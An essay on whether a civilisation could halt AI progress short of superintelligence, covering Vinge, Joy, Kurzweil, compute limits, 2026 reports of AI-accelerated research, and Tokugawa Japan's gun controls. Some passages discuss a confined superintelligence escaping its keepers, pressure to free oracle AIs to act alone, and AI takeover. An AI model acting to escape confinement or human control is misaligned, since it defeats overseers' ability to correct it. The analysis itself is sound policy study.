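# Whether technological civilisation can stop short of a technological singularity

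## What the question is, and Vinge's claim that the singularity is unavoidable

A technological singularity is the point at which machines smarter than people drive further progress, so that people can no longer predict or steer human affairs as they did before. The usual route to it is superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. General AI, or AGI, performs at human level across all cognitive domains. Some writers expect any civilisation that keeps improving its computers to reach AGI, then superintelligence, then a singularity. Others think a civilisation could stop before superintelligence and live for generations with advanced technology and some AI. Whether this is possible depends largely on whether rival states and companies can hold one another to a limit.

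The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966). He began by asserting that human survival depends on the early building of an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far outdoes any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so the machine could design better machines, and those could design even better ones. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century.

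Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, made "singularity" the common name for the event. In *Technological Singularity*, a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) quoted Good and added a consequence Good had not pursued, that such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He explained the speed-up by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run what-if experiments in their heads. Machines that ran those experiments much faster still would leave people behind as people left animals behind. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

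Usage still varies a little. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, applies the word to Good's explosion itself, while for Vinge the essential thing is that superhuman minds exist. A civilisation that never builds superintelligence avoids the machine-made singularity in both senses. Vinge also counted routes that have little to do with AI laboratories, including biological improvement of the human brain and interfaces so close that a person and a computer together count as superhuman. He suspected the interfaces would be easier than pure AI. Banning only large AI models would leave those routes open.

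### Vinge's two answers

Vinge asked whether people could avoid the singularity, and his first answer was that it might never happen. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had both argued that machine minds were not a practical prospect. Hardware was another source of doubt. Most participants at a 1992 workshop accepted an estimate that computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years, but a minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than was generally believed. If so, the computers of the day could have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain.

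Vinge expected that, if the doubters were right, hardware performance would start levelling off in the early 2000s because people would fail to automate the design work needed for further improvement. Computers would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". He thought people would probably see this as a golden age, and it would also be an end of progress.

His other answer takes up one short paragraph: "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will." Progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. Set out as premises, and granting that such machines are possible, the argument runs:

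- Each advance in automation gives whoever makes it an economic, military or even artistic advantage.
- A party that abstains leaves the advance to others.
- Nobody can enforce abstention on all parties.
- So somebody will make each advance, up to and including the one that brings superintelligence.

Vinge does not state the premise about enforcement, but the conclusion does not follow without it.

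There is a good economic case for the advantage. Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) point out in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for dealing with dangerous AI, that as machines take over tasks, those that remain are the ones that need flexibility. These make up a growing part of the economy, so the reward for a machine that can do them also grows. Vinge extends the pattern to the last advance, but the case is weaker there. He lists human extinction among the possible results, and a government that expected to perish whoever built the machine would gain nothing by building it first. The premise then holds only if some party believes its own machine would obey, which is quite likely when many parties are in the race.

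Rivalry makes this worse. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite the economist James Miller, who argues that developers take more risks as their number grows, because each reasons that someone else will take the risk anyway.

Vinge's argument is weakest on enforcement. He explains why one frightened government acting alone would fail, but not why all of them would fail together, even though shared fear is about the best condition for a treaty. Sotala and Yampolskiy supply some of the missing reasons. A single nation that refuses to cooperate might be enough for a catastrophe. An AGI project needs less infrastructure than a nuclear weapon, so a state could hide it more easily. Attempts to draw a clear line between narrow AI and AGI have failed. And if a dramatic demonstration persuaded governments to negotiate, full AGI might arrive before they had finished.

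They also give reasons to think enforcement could work. Cutting-edge research tends to need large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect. The researcher Carl Shulman suggested that states could admit AI systems as treaty inspectors without giving away secrets if the systems could report only violations. International rules also cover many technologies already. Taken together, both sets of reasons make enforcement look hard and uncertain, which is a much weaker conclusion than Vinge's "it will".

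### Which premise each response rejects

Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the proposals into action by society, external constraints on an AI, and constraints in its internal design. Sorting them by which step of Vinge's argument their supporters reject gives slightly different categories.

| Response | What its supporters would do | What they reject in Vinge's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | Wait, because AGI is impossible or very remote | That the machines can exist, or can exist soon |
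| Confined AI, oracles and tools | Build systems that answer questions and leave action to people | That the most capable version gives an advantage worth the danger |
| Relinquishment by conviction | Persuade researchers and states not to pursue the technology | That others will take up what one party leaves |
| Bans and limits on hardware | Outlaw AGI research, or cap the power of new processors | That nobody can enforce abstention |
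| Regulation | Set up review boards, treaties, surveillance, or AI systems that police other AI | That nobody can enforce abstention |
| Integration, human enhancement, safe design | Adapt institutions to AGI, keep pace with it, or give it good goals | Nothing: they accept that the machines will come |

Vinge argued that confining the machine would not work. He asked his readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than their prisoner. Over years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would find a way out. He thought building rules into the machine would also fail, because rules strict enough to work would make it less able than an unrestricted rival, and competition would favour the rival.

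Sotala and Yampolskiy see the same pressure in ordinary practice. Trading programs already decide in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each trade. Armed forces have been moving from weapons that wait for a human order towards weapons that a human only supervises. People running an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, would face similar pressure to let it act on its own wherever speed matters and the stakes are high. Sotala and Yampolskiy still count oracles and confinement among the more promising medium-term measures, mainly as ways of gaining time.

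They are harsher on relinquishment, which means choosing not to pursue a technology that people could have. They find no precedent for giving up a general, multi-use technology for good, and no theoretical reason to expect it, so they do not consider relinquishment viable. The environmentalist Bill McKibben had offered historical examples, including Japan's renunciation of firearms and China's of seafaring. They reply that Japan fought in the Second World War and China now has a navy. This is a fair objection to the claim that relinquishment can be permanent, but it does little to rule out a restraint that lasts two centuries, and a delay that long has some value.

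Some writers thought limits on hardware were more practical, since progress in chips depends on a few expensive factories that no one could build in secret. But Anthony Berglas, who had proposed destroying existing powerful processors, later said he no longer believed such restrictions could work.

They cautiously favour regulation because they think an arms race would be one of the worst outcomes, but they admit they do not know which form of regulation would be most effective.

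Two later ideas fit the map only loosely. A state that threatens to sabotage a rival's project makes being ahead less of an advantage, because the leader then risks being attacked. AI companies that propose a shared limit on the pace of development want to remove the fear that slowing down would let somebody else take the lead.

### What a stable intermediate state requires

Most of these proposals aim at a safe arrival, and fewer would keep a civilisation where it is. The survey does describe one such condition, "capped intelligence", in which some arrangement holds every AGI at a level roughly comparable with humans. An intermediate state could also sit lower, with no general AI at all. Either way, it is stable only if four things hold for generations:

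- Nobody crosses the line, whether on purpose or by accident.
- Crossing does not become so cheap that inspectors can no longer catch it.
- Political support outlasts the people who first agreed to the limit.
- The civilisation survives its other dangers, such as war and engineered disease.

Political support is easy to underrate. Sotala and Yampolskiy observe that lobbies shape legislation, and that rules fail when the researchers bound by them privately regard them as a nuisance. They also cite a warning that people will sabotage surveillance that intrudes too far on their privacy. A limit on AI would have to keep the support of people who had never seen the danger it guards against but could easily see the benefits it withheld.

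Small annual chances of failure add up. The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet, and the same arithmetic applies to the collapse of a limit. If the chance of collapse is a constant *h* each year, the chance that the limit still stands after *T* years is (1 − *h*)^*T*. After a century, that is 37 per cent if *h* is 1 per cent, and 90 per cent if *h* is 0.1 per cent. So a limit that looks solid to the generation that made it could still be likely to collapse within their grandchildren's lifetimes.

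Three things can keep a civilisation short of a singularity. A natural plateau, like the one in Vinge's first answer, comes from the difficulty of the problem and needs no enforcement. A pause is a halt meant to end on a set date or when developers meet some condition, such as a proof of safety. A permanent ban has no planned end, so it has to meet all four requirements indefinitely. A pause has to meet them only while it lasts, but its supporters also need a plan for what happens afterwards.

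### Computing power, better methods and two kinds of risk

Many proposals for stopping AI limit training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. A common rule of thumb estimates this as six times the number of adjustable values in the model times the number of word-pieces in its training text. A model with 100 billion adjustable values and 10 trillion word-pieces of training text would take 6 × 10^11 × 10^13, or 6 × 10^24 FLOP. That much calculation needs a great many specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Both laws and draft treaties have used compute thresholds, which are amounts of compute above which a rule applies.

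Such thresholds become less effective with algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that lower the compute needed to reach a given capability. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today and better methods halve the requirement every year. A rule against training runs above 10^25 FLOP blocks it at first. After a little more than three years the capability takes less compute than the threshold, and after ten it takes about 10^23 FLOP. The halving time is only an assumption, but any steady improvement has the same effect eventually. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, or restrict research into better methods as well.

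A pause in training large models can create a compute overhang. If factories go on making chips during the pause, unused capacity builds up, and whoever restarts first can move very fast. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a version without any pause, in which hardware improves faster than software. By the time somebody works out how to write an AGI, there may be enough cheap machines to run thousands or millions of copies.

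The last distinction is between state risk, which grows with the time a civilisation spends in some condition, and step risk, which comes from each advance to a new condition. Asteroids are the standard example of state risk. If civilisation-threatening impacts happen once per hundred thousand years on average, a rate that is not ruled out under some models, the chance of one is just under 0.1 per cent in a century and roughly double that in two. Switching on the first superintelligence would be a step, and delaying it by a year reduces the danger only if somebody uses the year to make the machine safer. A civilisation that stops avoids the step risk but remains exposed to the state risk. Good's opening line, that survival depends on building the machine early, implies that the state risk is greater.

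### Where AI stands in late 2026

The most detailed evidence on machines that help to build their successors comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In September 2026 it said that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, then published the results of eleven weeks with the company's internal data. Its best guess is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributes roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI use, though staff still use the models mainly as assistants. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment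 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

An intelligence explosion requires each generation of machines to keep shortening the wait for the next, so a single increase in pace is not enough. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Anthropic's test scores as a line that became about twice as steep around October 2025. That change could be the start of a self-sustaining process, or a single gain after which progress continues at a new constant speed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reports strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures by April 2026, but attributes it to reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. So the speed-up is probably real, but nobody has yet shown that it sustains itself.

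On 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the company based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes this line with some scorn for the company's motives.

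Good's forecast for the twentieth century failed, and Vinge's forecast period runs until the end of 2030. The plateau Vinge imagined would happen only if people failed to automate the design work behind further progress, and machines now do part of that work at Anthropic. METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further advances over the next twelve months, though it says it has no confidence in that conclusion.

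## Giving up whole technologies: Bill Joy's proposal of 2000

The best-known advocate of relinquishment is Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000), an essay for the magazine Wired, he asked people to stop developing the most dangerous technologies, by not seeking certain kinds of knowledge. He had worked on the Unix operating system and the Java programming language, so he was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology. He began to worry in 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that people were going to become robots or merge with them. Joy found the forecast credible and thought Kurzweil was understating the danger.

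### From self-replication to forbidden knowledge

Joy considered genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together. In nanotechnology, he worried mainly about "assemblers", molecular machines that would build things, including copies of themselves, from very small parts.

Building a nuclear weapon took rare raw materials and closely guarded information, and chemical and biological weapons programmes tended to need large-scale work. Joy thought the new technologies would require only knowledge, not rare materials or large facilities, so an individual or a small group could do the kind of harm that only states had been able to do. He called this "knowledge-enabled mass destruction".

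Self-replication multiplies the harm because a machine that copies itself can spread from a single accident, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of assemblers, imagined one that takes a thousand seconds to make a copy. After ten hours it would have doubled 36 times, giving 2^36, or about 69 billion machines, if the raw materials lasted. The materials would run out at some point, but Joy's argument depends only on the machines doing terrible damage before then.

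Joy thought the breakthrough to assemblers was quite likely within twenty years. By 2030 he expected computers a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000, which means a doubling every eighteen months. That seemed to him enough for an intelligent robot, and he saw only a small step from there to robots that make improved copies of themselves. His proposal would therefore block Vinge's route to the singularity along with two other dangers.

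Joy considered two alternatives to relinquishment. People could leave Earth, but they might take their problems with them. Or they could build defences, such as the nanotechnological immune system that Drexler had proposed for the whole biosphere. Joy objected that such a system could attack the biosphere, as a human immune system sometimes attacks the body, and that any shield against these technologies would be at least as dangerous as the things it was meant to stop. He concluded that relinquishment was the only realistic choice. This argument by elimination depends heavily on whether defences are hopeless, and Joy supports that claim with little more than the examples of Drexler's shield and the troubled American plan for missile defence.

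A limit on knowledge also has to come before the discovery. People have to mine and refine uranium, but they can copy an idea freely and can't withdraw it once it has spread.

### How Joy would enforce it

Joy thought checking compliance would be difficult but possible. He wanted a system like the one for biological weapons, but much larger and covering computer networks as well as laboratories. Companies would have to open up their work, and he suggested new forms of intellectual property protection to make this acceptable to them. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report violations, even at great personal sacrifice. He cited as a precedent the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, a policy that the Biological Weapons Convention later made international.

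Joy acknowledged that the main difficulty was verifying a ban, which gets harder as forbidden work becomes harder to tell from legitimate work. Verification was simpler for nuclear weapons because military and commercial uses were reasonably separate and radioactivity is easy to measure. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics have no such clear division, and companies were developing them for profit.

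Joy seems not to have noticed how much his account of the danger undermines his remedy. If a small group needs only knowledge and ordinary equipment, inspectors have very little to look for. Effective inspection would have to cover so many laboratories and private computers that it would come close to total surveillance. A professional oath would restrain conscientious scientists, but not the "extreme individuals" he feared. He also did not list the research he wanted to stop, and hoped that people would work this out once they agreed on what they wanted.

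In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the futurist Max More saw no way to hold back every company, government and hidden group in the world. He argued that states had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading, even though those weapons are frightening and fairly easy to detect. He called voluntary relinquishment a utopian fantasy and enforced relinquishment a dystopia.

Joy's remedy suits large AI models better than it suits genetics, because inspectors can count the chips used to train the models. Nobody could have known this when Joy wrote his essay.

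### Kurzweil's narrower version

Kurzweil accepted most of what Joy wrote about the dangers and often defended him against people who thought the technologies impossible, but he disagreed with Joy about how much to give up. In *Promise and Peril* (2000), Kurzweil opposed abandoning whole fields and proposed "fine-grained relinquishment", which means giving up particular dangerous capabilities and continuing with the rest.

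His main example was a guideline from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had founded, under which nanotechnologists would agree not to develop physical devices that can copy themselves in a natural environment. Another was the "broadcast architecture" of the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle, in which a replicating machine has to fetch its instructions from a secure central server instead of carrying them, so the people who run the server can refuse to send them. Living cells cannot work like this, because each carries its own DNA.

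Kurzweil thought broad bans were unworkable because nanotechnology comes from engineers in hundreds of fields making parts smaller, not from a single field that could be banned. He told a committee of the US House of Representatives in *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003) that, by his models, technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a part one micrometre across would shrink to about 32 nanometres in twenty years. He expected most technology to count as nanotechnology by the 2020s. Stopping this shrinking would mean stopping nearly all technology, which he thought only a totalitarian state could do.

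He also thought a ban would make the dangers worse. Work would continue underground, the least responsible people would have all the expertise, and law-abiding people would fall behind on defences. He noted that a scientist working on an antidote needs approval from the US drug regulator, while a bioterrorist does not.

The argument that a ban would drive research underground is stronger for some technologies than for others. A hidden group might well manage with a small biology laboratory, but it could hardly hide a modern chip factory, and a secret project without good chips would be slow. Banned research is unlikely to continue at full speed wherever it needs large and visible investment, though Kurzweil writes as though it would.

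Kurzweil cited computer viruses as evidence that defences can work, estimating that the harm they do is much less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit of computers and networks. He admitted that these viruses rarely kill anyone, and argued that people would respond far more seriously to something that did. This is only partly reassuring, because a defence that stops nearly every attack is good enough for office computers, but civilisation might not recover from a single failure against a sufficiently bad plague. In a letter to Wired, Kurzweil conceded that fine-grained relinquishment would not solve the problem by itself and would mainly give people more time to build defences.

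His version works best when people can do without the dangerous capability. Nanotechnology seems to meet that condition, since Drexler later argued that factories made of fixed machines could do molecular manufacturing without free-living replicators. A comparable rule for machine intelligence might forbid AI systems from designing their successors without human direction. AI companies would find that capability harder to give up, because they already use their models to speed up research on the next ones, and they gain more from this as the models need less direction.

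The US government did not take up Joy's idea. In 2003 Kurzweil testified at the House Science Committee's *Hearing on H.R. 766, The Nanotechnology Research and Development Act of 2003* (2003), which concerned a bill to authorise up to $350 million for nanoscale research at the National Science Foundation.

### The restraints Joy left out

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked how society shapes technology. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they recalled that forecasters in the 1950s had promised a nuclear power plant in every home. Environmentalists, worried neighbours, regulators and treaties slowed the spread of nuclear power almost to a halt, which nobody would have predicted by studying only reactors.

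*Don't Count Society Out* (2001) gives two examples of technologies that had looked unstoppable. As late as 1974, experts predicted about 4,000 American nuclear plants by the end of the century, but the actual number was about 100. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protests and boycotts changed their prospects within a few years. Aventis CropScience earned less than $1 million from licensing a modified corn called StarLink, then faced costs of hundreds of millions when the corn turned up in other crops.

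They also accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", as if every step after the first were trivial. A replicator needs a suitable environment, and people can change the environment, as they did when they used sanitation to fight disease. A virus that kills its hosts too quickly destroys its own means of spreading. False alarms also harm people. The economist Thomas Malthus calculated that the population would grow 256-fold by 2000 if nothing held it back, while food production grew only ninefold. The population grew about sixfold, but by then his reasoning had helped to justify harsh treatment of the poor.

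These examples show that a society can hold back a profitable technology without a world government or a plan, but they are less helpful to somebody who wants to stop at a chosen point. Public opposition held back nuclear power stations, but it did not stop India and Pakistan from acquiring nuclear weapons. Such opposition works best against products that customers can refuse or neighbours can see, and less well against an AI model that a company uses inside its own laboratory.

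Brown and Duguid felt calm about machine intelligence because of their own technical forecast about robots as well as their social argument. They wrote that robots could not learn in any significant way and would lack common sense for a long time. They also cited a 2000 conference on humanoid robots, where experts rated the possibility that robots would eventually displace people at zero on a scale of zero to five.

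### Whether the good parts can be kept without the bad

Joy and Kurzweil both assumed that people can give up some technology and keep the rest. Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematics professor, denied this. According to *The Unabomber's Ethics*, he killed three people and wounded 23 with mail bombs between 1978 and 1995. The Washington Post (1995) printed his manifesto after he threatened to step up the killings. Joy considered Kaczynski's actions criminally insane, but saw some merit in a passage in the manifesto about people becoming too dependent on machines to turn them off, and felt obliged to answer it.

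In *Industrial society and its future*, Kaczynski (1995) called modern technology "a unified system in which all parts are dependent on one another". His example was medicine, which needs chemistry, physics, biology and computer science, as well as a rich economy to pay for the equipment. He concluded from this that nobody can keep the good parts of technology and discard the bad.

Kaczynski also argued that restrictions on technology would fail over time. Each new technique looks desirable by itself, and people come to depend on it. Laws and customs eventually break down, but a technique remains available for as long as the civilisation lasts. If a society managed to ban the genetic engineering of people, the method would still be there when the ban lapsed. Reformers would relax after their victory while scientists went on working. He concluded that only overthrowing the whole industrial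 system would be enough.

Kurzweil agreed that the benefits and dangers are deeply entangled, but he thought the benefits were much larger, so he wanted to keep the system and manage it. If the benefits could not be separated from the dangers at all, both Joy's proposal and fine-grained relinquishment would fail.

Technologies are only partly interdependent, because dependence often runs in one direction. People can give up a final product without losing the science behind it. They can stop making nerve gas, for example, and still have the chemistry that medicine depends on. It is harder to give up tools and skills that many products share.

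An AI system that reads medical scans and a general AI model can run on the same kinds of chips, and both learn by adjusting the values in a neural network to reduce errors. A ban on the chips or the methods would therefore stop both. But the two can differ greatly in how much compute their training takes. Suppose the scan reader has 100 million adjustable values and trains on 100 billion pieces of data. By the usual rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per value per piece of data, its training takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP. The general model in the introduction took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a hundred thousand times as much. A compute threshold between these two figures would block the general model and allow the scan reader.

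Separating medical AI from general AI would still deprive hospitals of a general model that might read a scan, compare it with the patient's history and suggest a treatment. Money from medical AI would also help to pay for better chips, and a better training method found in medical work could make general models cheaper to build. So Kaczynski was right that a society could not keep medical AI and get rid of the means of making general AI. This does not mean that somebody has to use those means, but people would have to keep enforcing the limit on general AI for as long as they kept the medical systems.

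This makes Kaczynski's argument about time more serious than his argument about inseparability. Supporters of a ban have to defend it every year, and a single defeat may be enough to end it. Kaczynski thought a ban would probably collapse soon because society was changing so fast. His example was environmental law, where barriers that had looked secure began to weaken within a few years when the political mood changed. This one example is weak evidence that no ban could last for several generations.

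### McKibben's case for having enough

Joy wanted limits mainly because he feared what would happen without them. In *Enough* (2003), the environmentalist Bill McKibben argued that a permanent stopping point was desirable in itself. He mainly opposed germline engineering, which changes genes that a child will pass on to its own descendants, and he made a similar case against advanced robotics and nanotechnology. He thought these technologies were dangerous, but he would have objected even if they worked exactly as promised.

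McKibben, a runner, used marathons as an example. He argued that a race means something because the runner finds out what he can do. If the runner's parents had bought him extra endurance before birth, he could never be sure the achievement was his. McKibben did not object to treating disease in people already alive. He thought that people in rich countries already had long lives, comfort and enough challenges, and that further power over human nature would take away more than it gave. Joy touched on this argument in his essay when he doubted that perpetual growth or near-immortality would make anyone happy.

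A limit based on McKibben's reasons could be more durable than one based on fear. If engineers ever showed that superintelligence was safe, they would remove Joy's main objection but not McKibben's. But each new generation would have to agree that it had enough, and people who are ill or poor have good reason to disagree. It is also hard to say why people should stop now. Kurzweil told the House committee that human life expectancy was 37 years in 1800. If people had decided then that they had enough, their descendants would have missed much of the comfort McKibben wanted to preserve. McKibben would answer that he draws the line at changing human nature, well beyond ordinary medicine. That line is fairly clear for genes but much less so for AI, because one system could both cure diseases and take over the work that gives people a sense of purpose.

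### The three technologies after 26 years

Some of Joy's forecasts have held up much better than others. In genetics, biologists can now edit genes and order custom DNA sequences far more cheaply than in 2000, but nobody is known to have released an engineered plague that killed on a large scale. The same knowledge helped researchers to produce covid vaccines in under a year, which supports Kurzweil's view that a broad ban would weaken defences. The absence of such an attack so far is only weak evidence that Joy was wrong about the danger. If the chance of an attack were 1 per cent a year, the chance of 26 years without one would be 77 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, it would be 26 per cent.

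The forecast about nanotechnology failed, because nobody built a self-replicating assembler within the twenty years. Chipmakers do work at the scale of nanometres, so Kurzweil was right if "nanotechnology" is taken broadly. If governments had banned the whole field in 2000, they would have given up useful chips and materials to prevent a machine that still does not exist.

Joy's most accurate predictions were about machine intelligence, although 2030 has not arrived and no robot reproduces itself. His critics were too confident on this subject. The MIT computer scientist Michael Dertouzos, in a reply excerpted in the Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, objected that faster chips would not necessarily make machines smarter. Yet faster chips did much to make it practical to train models on huge amounts of text, and developers now use those models to help build new ones.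 Joy was still wrong about how machine intelligence would develop. He expected circuits made from single molecules to keep computers improving, but chipmakers kept using silicon, and the most capable AI appeared as software in data centres before it appeared in robots.

Dertouzos also made a better objection, which was that there is little hope of judging technologies before they exist when people cannot agree whether cars have been good for society on balance, even after decades of use. The forecasts made in 2000 mostly support his view. A policy based on Joy's forecasts would have restricted nanotechnology far too much, and one based on his critics' forecasts would have neglected AI.

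Joy thought it was risky to wait for evidence, because the last step to self-replication could come suddenly and nobody can take back knowledge once it is out. A limit that applies once tests show machines have reached a set level of capability would rely less on long forecasts, but it would help only if the tests detected the danger before somebody took the last step.

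## Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Japan's treatment of the gun, one of McKibben's examples, is the case writers most often cite as proof that an advanced society can give up a technology. Lords in sixteenth-century Japan armed thousands of men with guns. The Tokugawa family then won control of the country, and from 1607 its government, the shogunate, limited who could make, buy and fire guns. Japan had almost no wars for the next two centuries, and in the 1840s its people were still using much the same guns. Historians now doubt that the Japanese gave up guns at all. More accurately, the Japanese stopped improving guns and mostly stopped using them against one another, so the case is closer to an intermediate state than to relinquishment.

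### From two guns to thousands

In 1543 Portuguese traders sheltered from a storm at Tanegashima, an island in southern Japan. The island's lord bought two of their matchlocks, guns fired with a smouldering cord, and told a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a page from the Japanese ministry responsible for tourism (MLIT). Smiths in several regions were making matchlocks within ten years.

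Japan's lords had been fighting each other for generations, so they had good reason to buy guns. Lorge (2012) writes in *Japan and the wars of unification* that guns became indispensable to Japanese armies soon after 1543. By the usual account, the warlord Oda Nobunaga had 10,000 gunners at the battle of Nagashino in 1575. In *Tools and regalia*, a survey of firearms under the Tokugawa, Galindo García (2026) suspects that he had fewer, but estimates that gunners made up about 30 per cent of Japanese forces by the time of the Korean invasions of the 1590s. In 1600, the year Tokugawa Ieyasu defeated his main rivals, one northern lord fielded 1,200 gunners in a force of about 2,700.

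### How the limits worked

The shogunate began by controlling the gunmakers. In 1607 it ordered them to concentrate at Nagahama, in central Japan, and barred them from moving to another province or sharing their methods. They had to report to the capital, Edo (now Tokyo), before selling a gun. A magistrate supervised them, and the shogunate paid them a stipend whether or not they made anything, so that they would not need to sell in secret. About 44 families worked under this system by 1625. From 1632, officials controlled gunpowder and ammunition in a similar way. The port of Sakai, near Osaka, kept a large gun industry, but its smiths also needed approval for their sales.

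Nagahama produced very few guns. Galindo García gives totals of 387 for 1625 to 1673 and 284 for 1706 to 1714. The blogger lupusyonderboy, in *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)*, reads almost the same figures as yearly orders. Even on that reading, Nagahama would have needed more than 30 years to equip Nobunaga's 10,000 gunners.

The shogunate also kept the lords short of money and allies. From 1635 they had to travel regularly to Edo with a costly retinue and keep a second household there, where their wives and heirs lived as hostages. Guards on the main roads searched for guns entering the city and hostages trying to leave it. Lords could not easily buy weapons abroad either, because the shogunate restricted ocean-going ships and expelled the Portuguese in 1639. Dutch, Chinese and Korean traders still came, however, and Smith's *Five Myths About Early Modern Japan* treats the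 story of an isolated Japan as a myth.

Commoners kept more weapons than the laws suggest. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who ruled before the Tokugawa, ordered peasants to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. His officials mostly collected blades. Their list for Kaga province has 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns. The Tokugawa later licensed village guns for hunting and scaring animals away from crops, first around Edo and then, from the 1680s, across the country.

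Villages handled much of the daily control of guns. *Giving Up the Gun?* (Enomoto, 2018) describes one village that refused to let a man keep his gun for another year because his neighbours thought him selfish, and gave it to somebody they trusted. The shogunate backed this control with brutal threats. Under an order of 1610, it would kill everyone in a village if villagers used weapons in a dispute over land or water.

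### Whether Japan gave up the gun

Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, made the case famous with *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). He argued that the Japanese stopped using guns after 1637 and became almost entirely gun-free for over 200 years. He attributed much of this to the samurai, the hereditary warrior class, who valued swordsmanship and disliked a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman. He cited an American naval officer who landed on Tanegashima in 1855 and reported that the islanders hardly seemed to know what a gun was for.

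Perrin's readers quickly applied the story to their own time. An article from the Nippon Foundation presents it as a model for controlling nuclear weapons. Perrin also thought the story proved that a prosperous and civilised country can do without economic growth. Reviewing the book in *A Giant Step Back*, Watt (1979) enjoyed the history but did not think it proved this.

Historians of Japan have been much harsher. Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, found that guns were surprisingly common in villages, where for most of the period people regarded them as farm tools. Enomoto gathers the counts that Japanese historians have published:

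| Place and year | Guns recorded |
|---|---|
| Major parts of Kumamoto domain, 1641 | 2,173 held by peasants |
| Matsumoto domain, 1687 | More than 1,000 held by peasants, 200 by samurai |
| Villages on Shiiba mountain, 1745 | 436 among 955 households |
| The same villages, 1836 | 586 |

One estimate for the whole country is 150,000 to 200,000 guns. These records are much better evidence than one officer's impression of one island.

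Perrin also seems to have been wrong that the samurai despised guns. Gunnery schools produced 72 scrolls on marksmanship between 1608 and 1621, and the shogun began firing a ceremonial salvo at New Year in 1620. *Displaying authority* (Lauro, 2012) documents the growing use of guns in parades and other displays of power. The samurai had an interest in being the only people who carried arms for use as weapons, and they guarded the right to wear two swords as a mark of rank, but neither required them to despise guns.

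There is more disagreement about why gunmaking declined. The historian Conrad Totman, whose review of Perrin lupusyonderboy quotes, wrote that "Guns went out of style because war ended". Alexander Astroth defended part of Perrin's case, arguing that the shogunate deliberately shut the industry down. The figures for Sakai suggest that both were partly right, and that peace removed the military demand while regulation limited the rest. If peace alone had caused the decline, output should have fallen soon after 1615, when the Tokugawa defeated their last serious enemies. But it rose from about 290 guns a year in the 1620s to about 2,500 in the 1660s, probably because farmers wanted guns and could now get licences. It then fell to 500 a year or fewer by around 1700, with the steepest drops coming after the shogunate tightened its rules, first around Edo and then nationwide.

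The strongest part of Perrin's account is that firearm development stopped. By 1643 the Japanese knew about flintlocks, which use a spark instead of a burning cord, and a Dutch captain gave one to the shogun in 1721. Japan did not adopt them widely, although European armies did. Gunsmiths with few customers and a guaranteed stipend had little reason to experiment, and farmers did not need better guns to scare away boars.

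### Why the lords did not rearm

The limit depended on the absence of both internal competition, which is rivalry among the parties a rule covers, and external competition, which comes from rivals it does not reach. The shogunate suppressed rivalry among the lords by force and by holding hostages. Because of distance and luck, no foreign power tried to conquer Japan during those two centuries.

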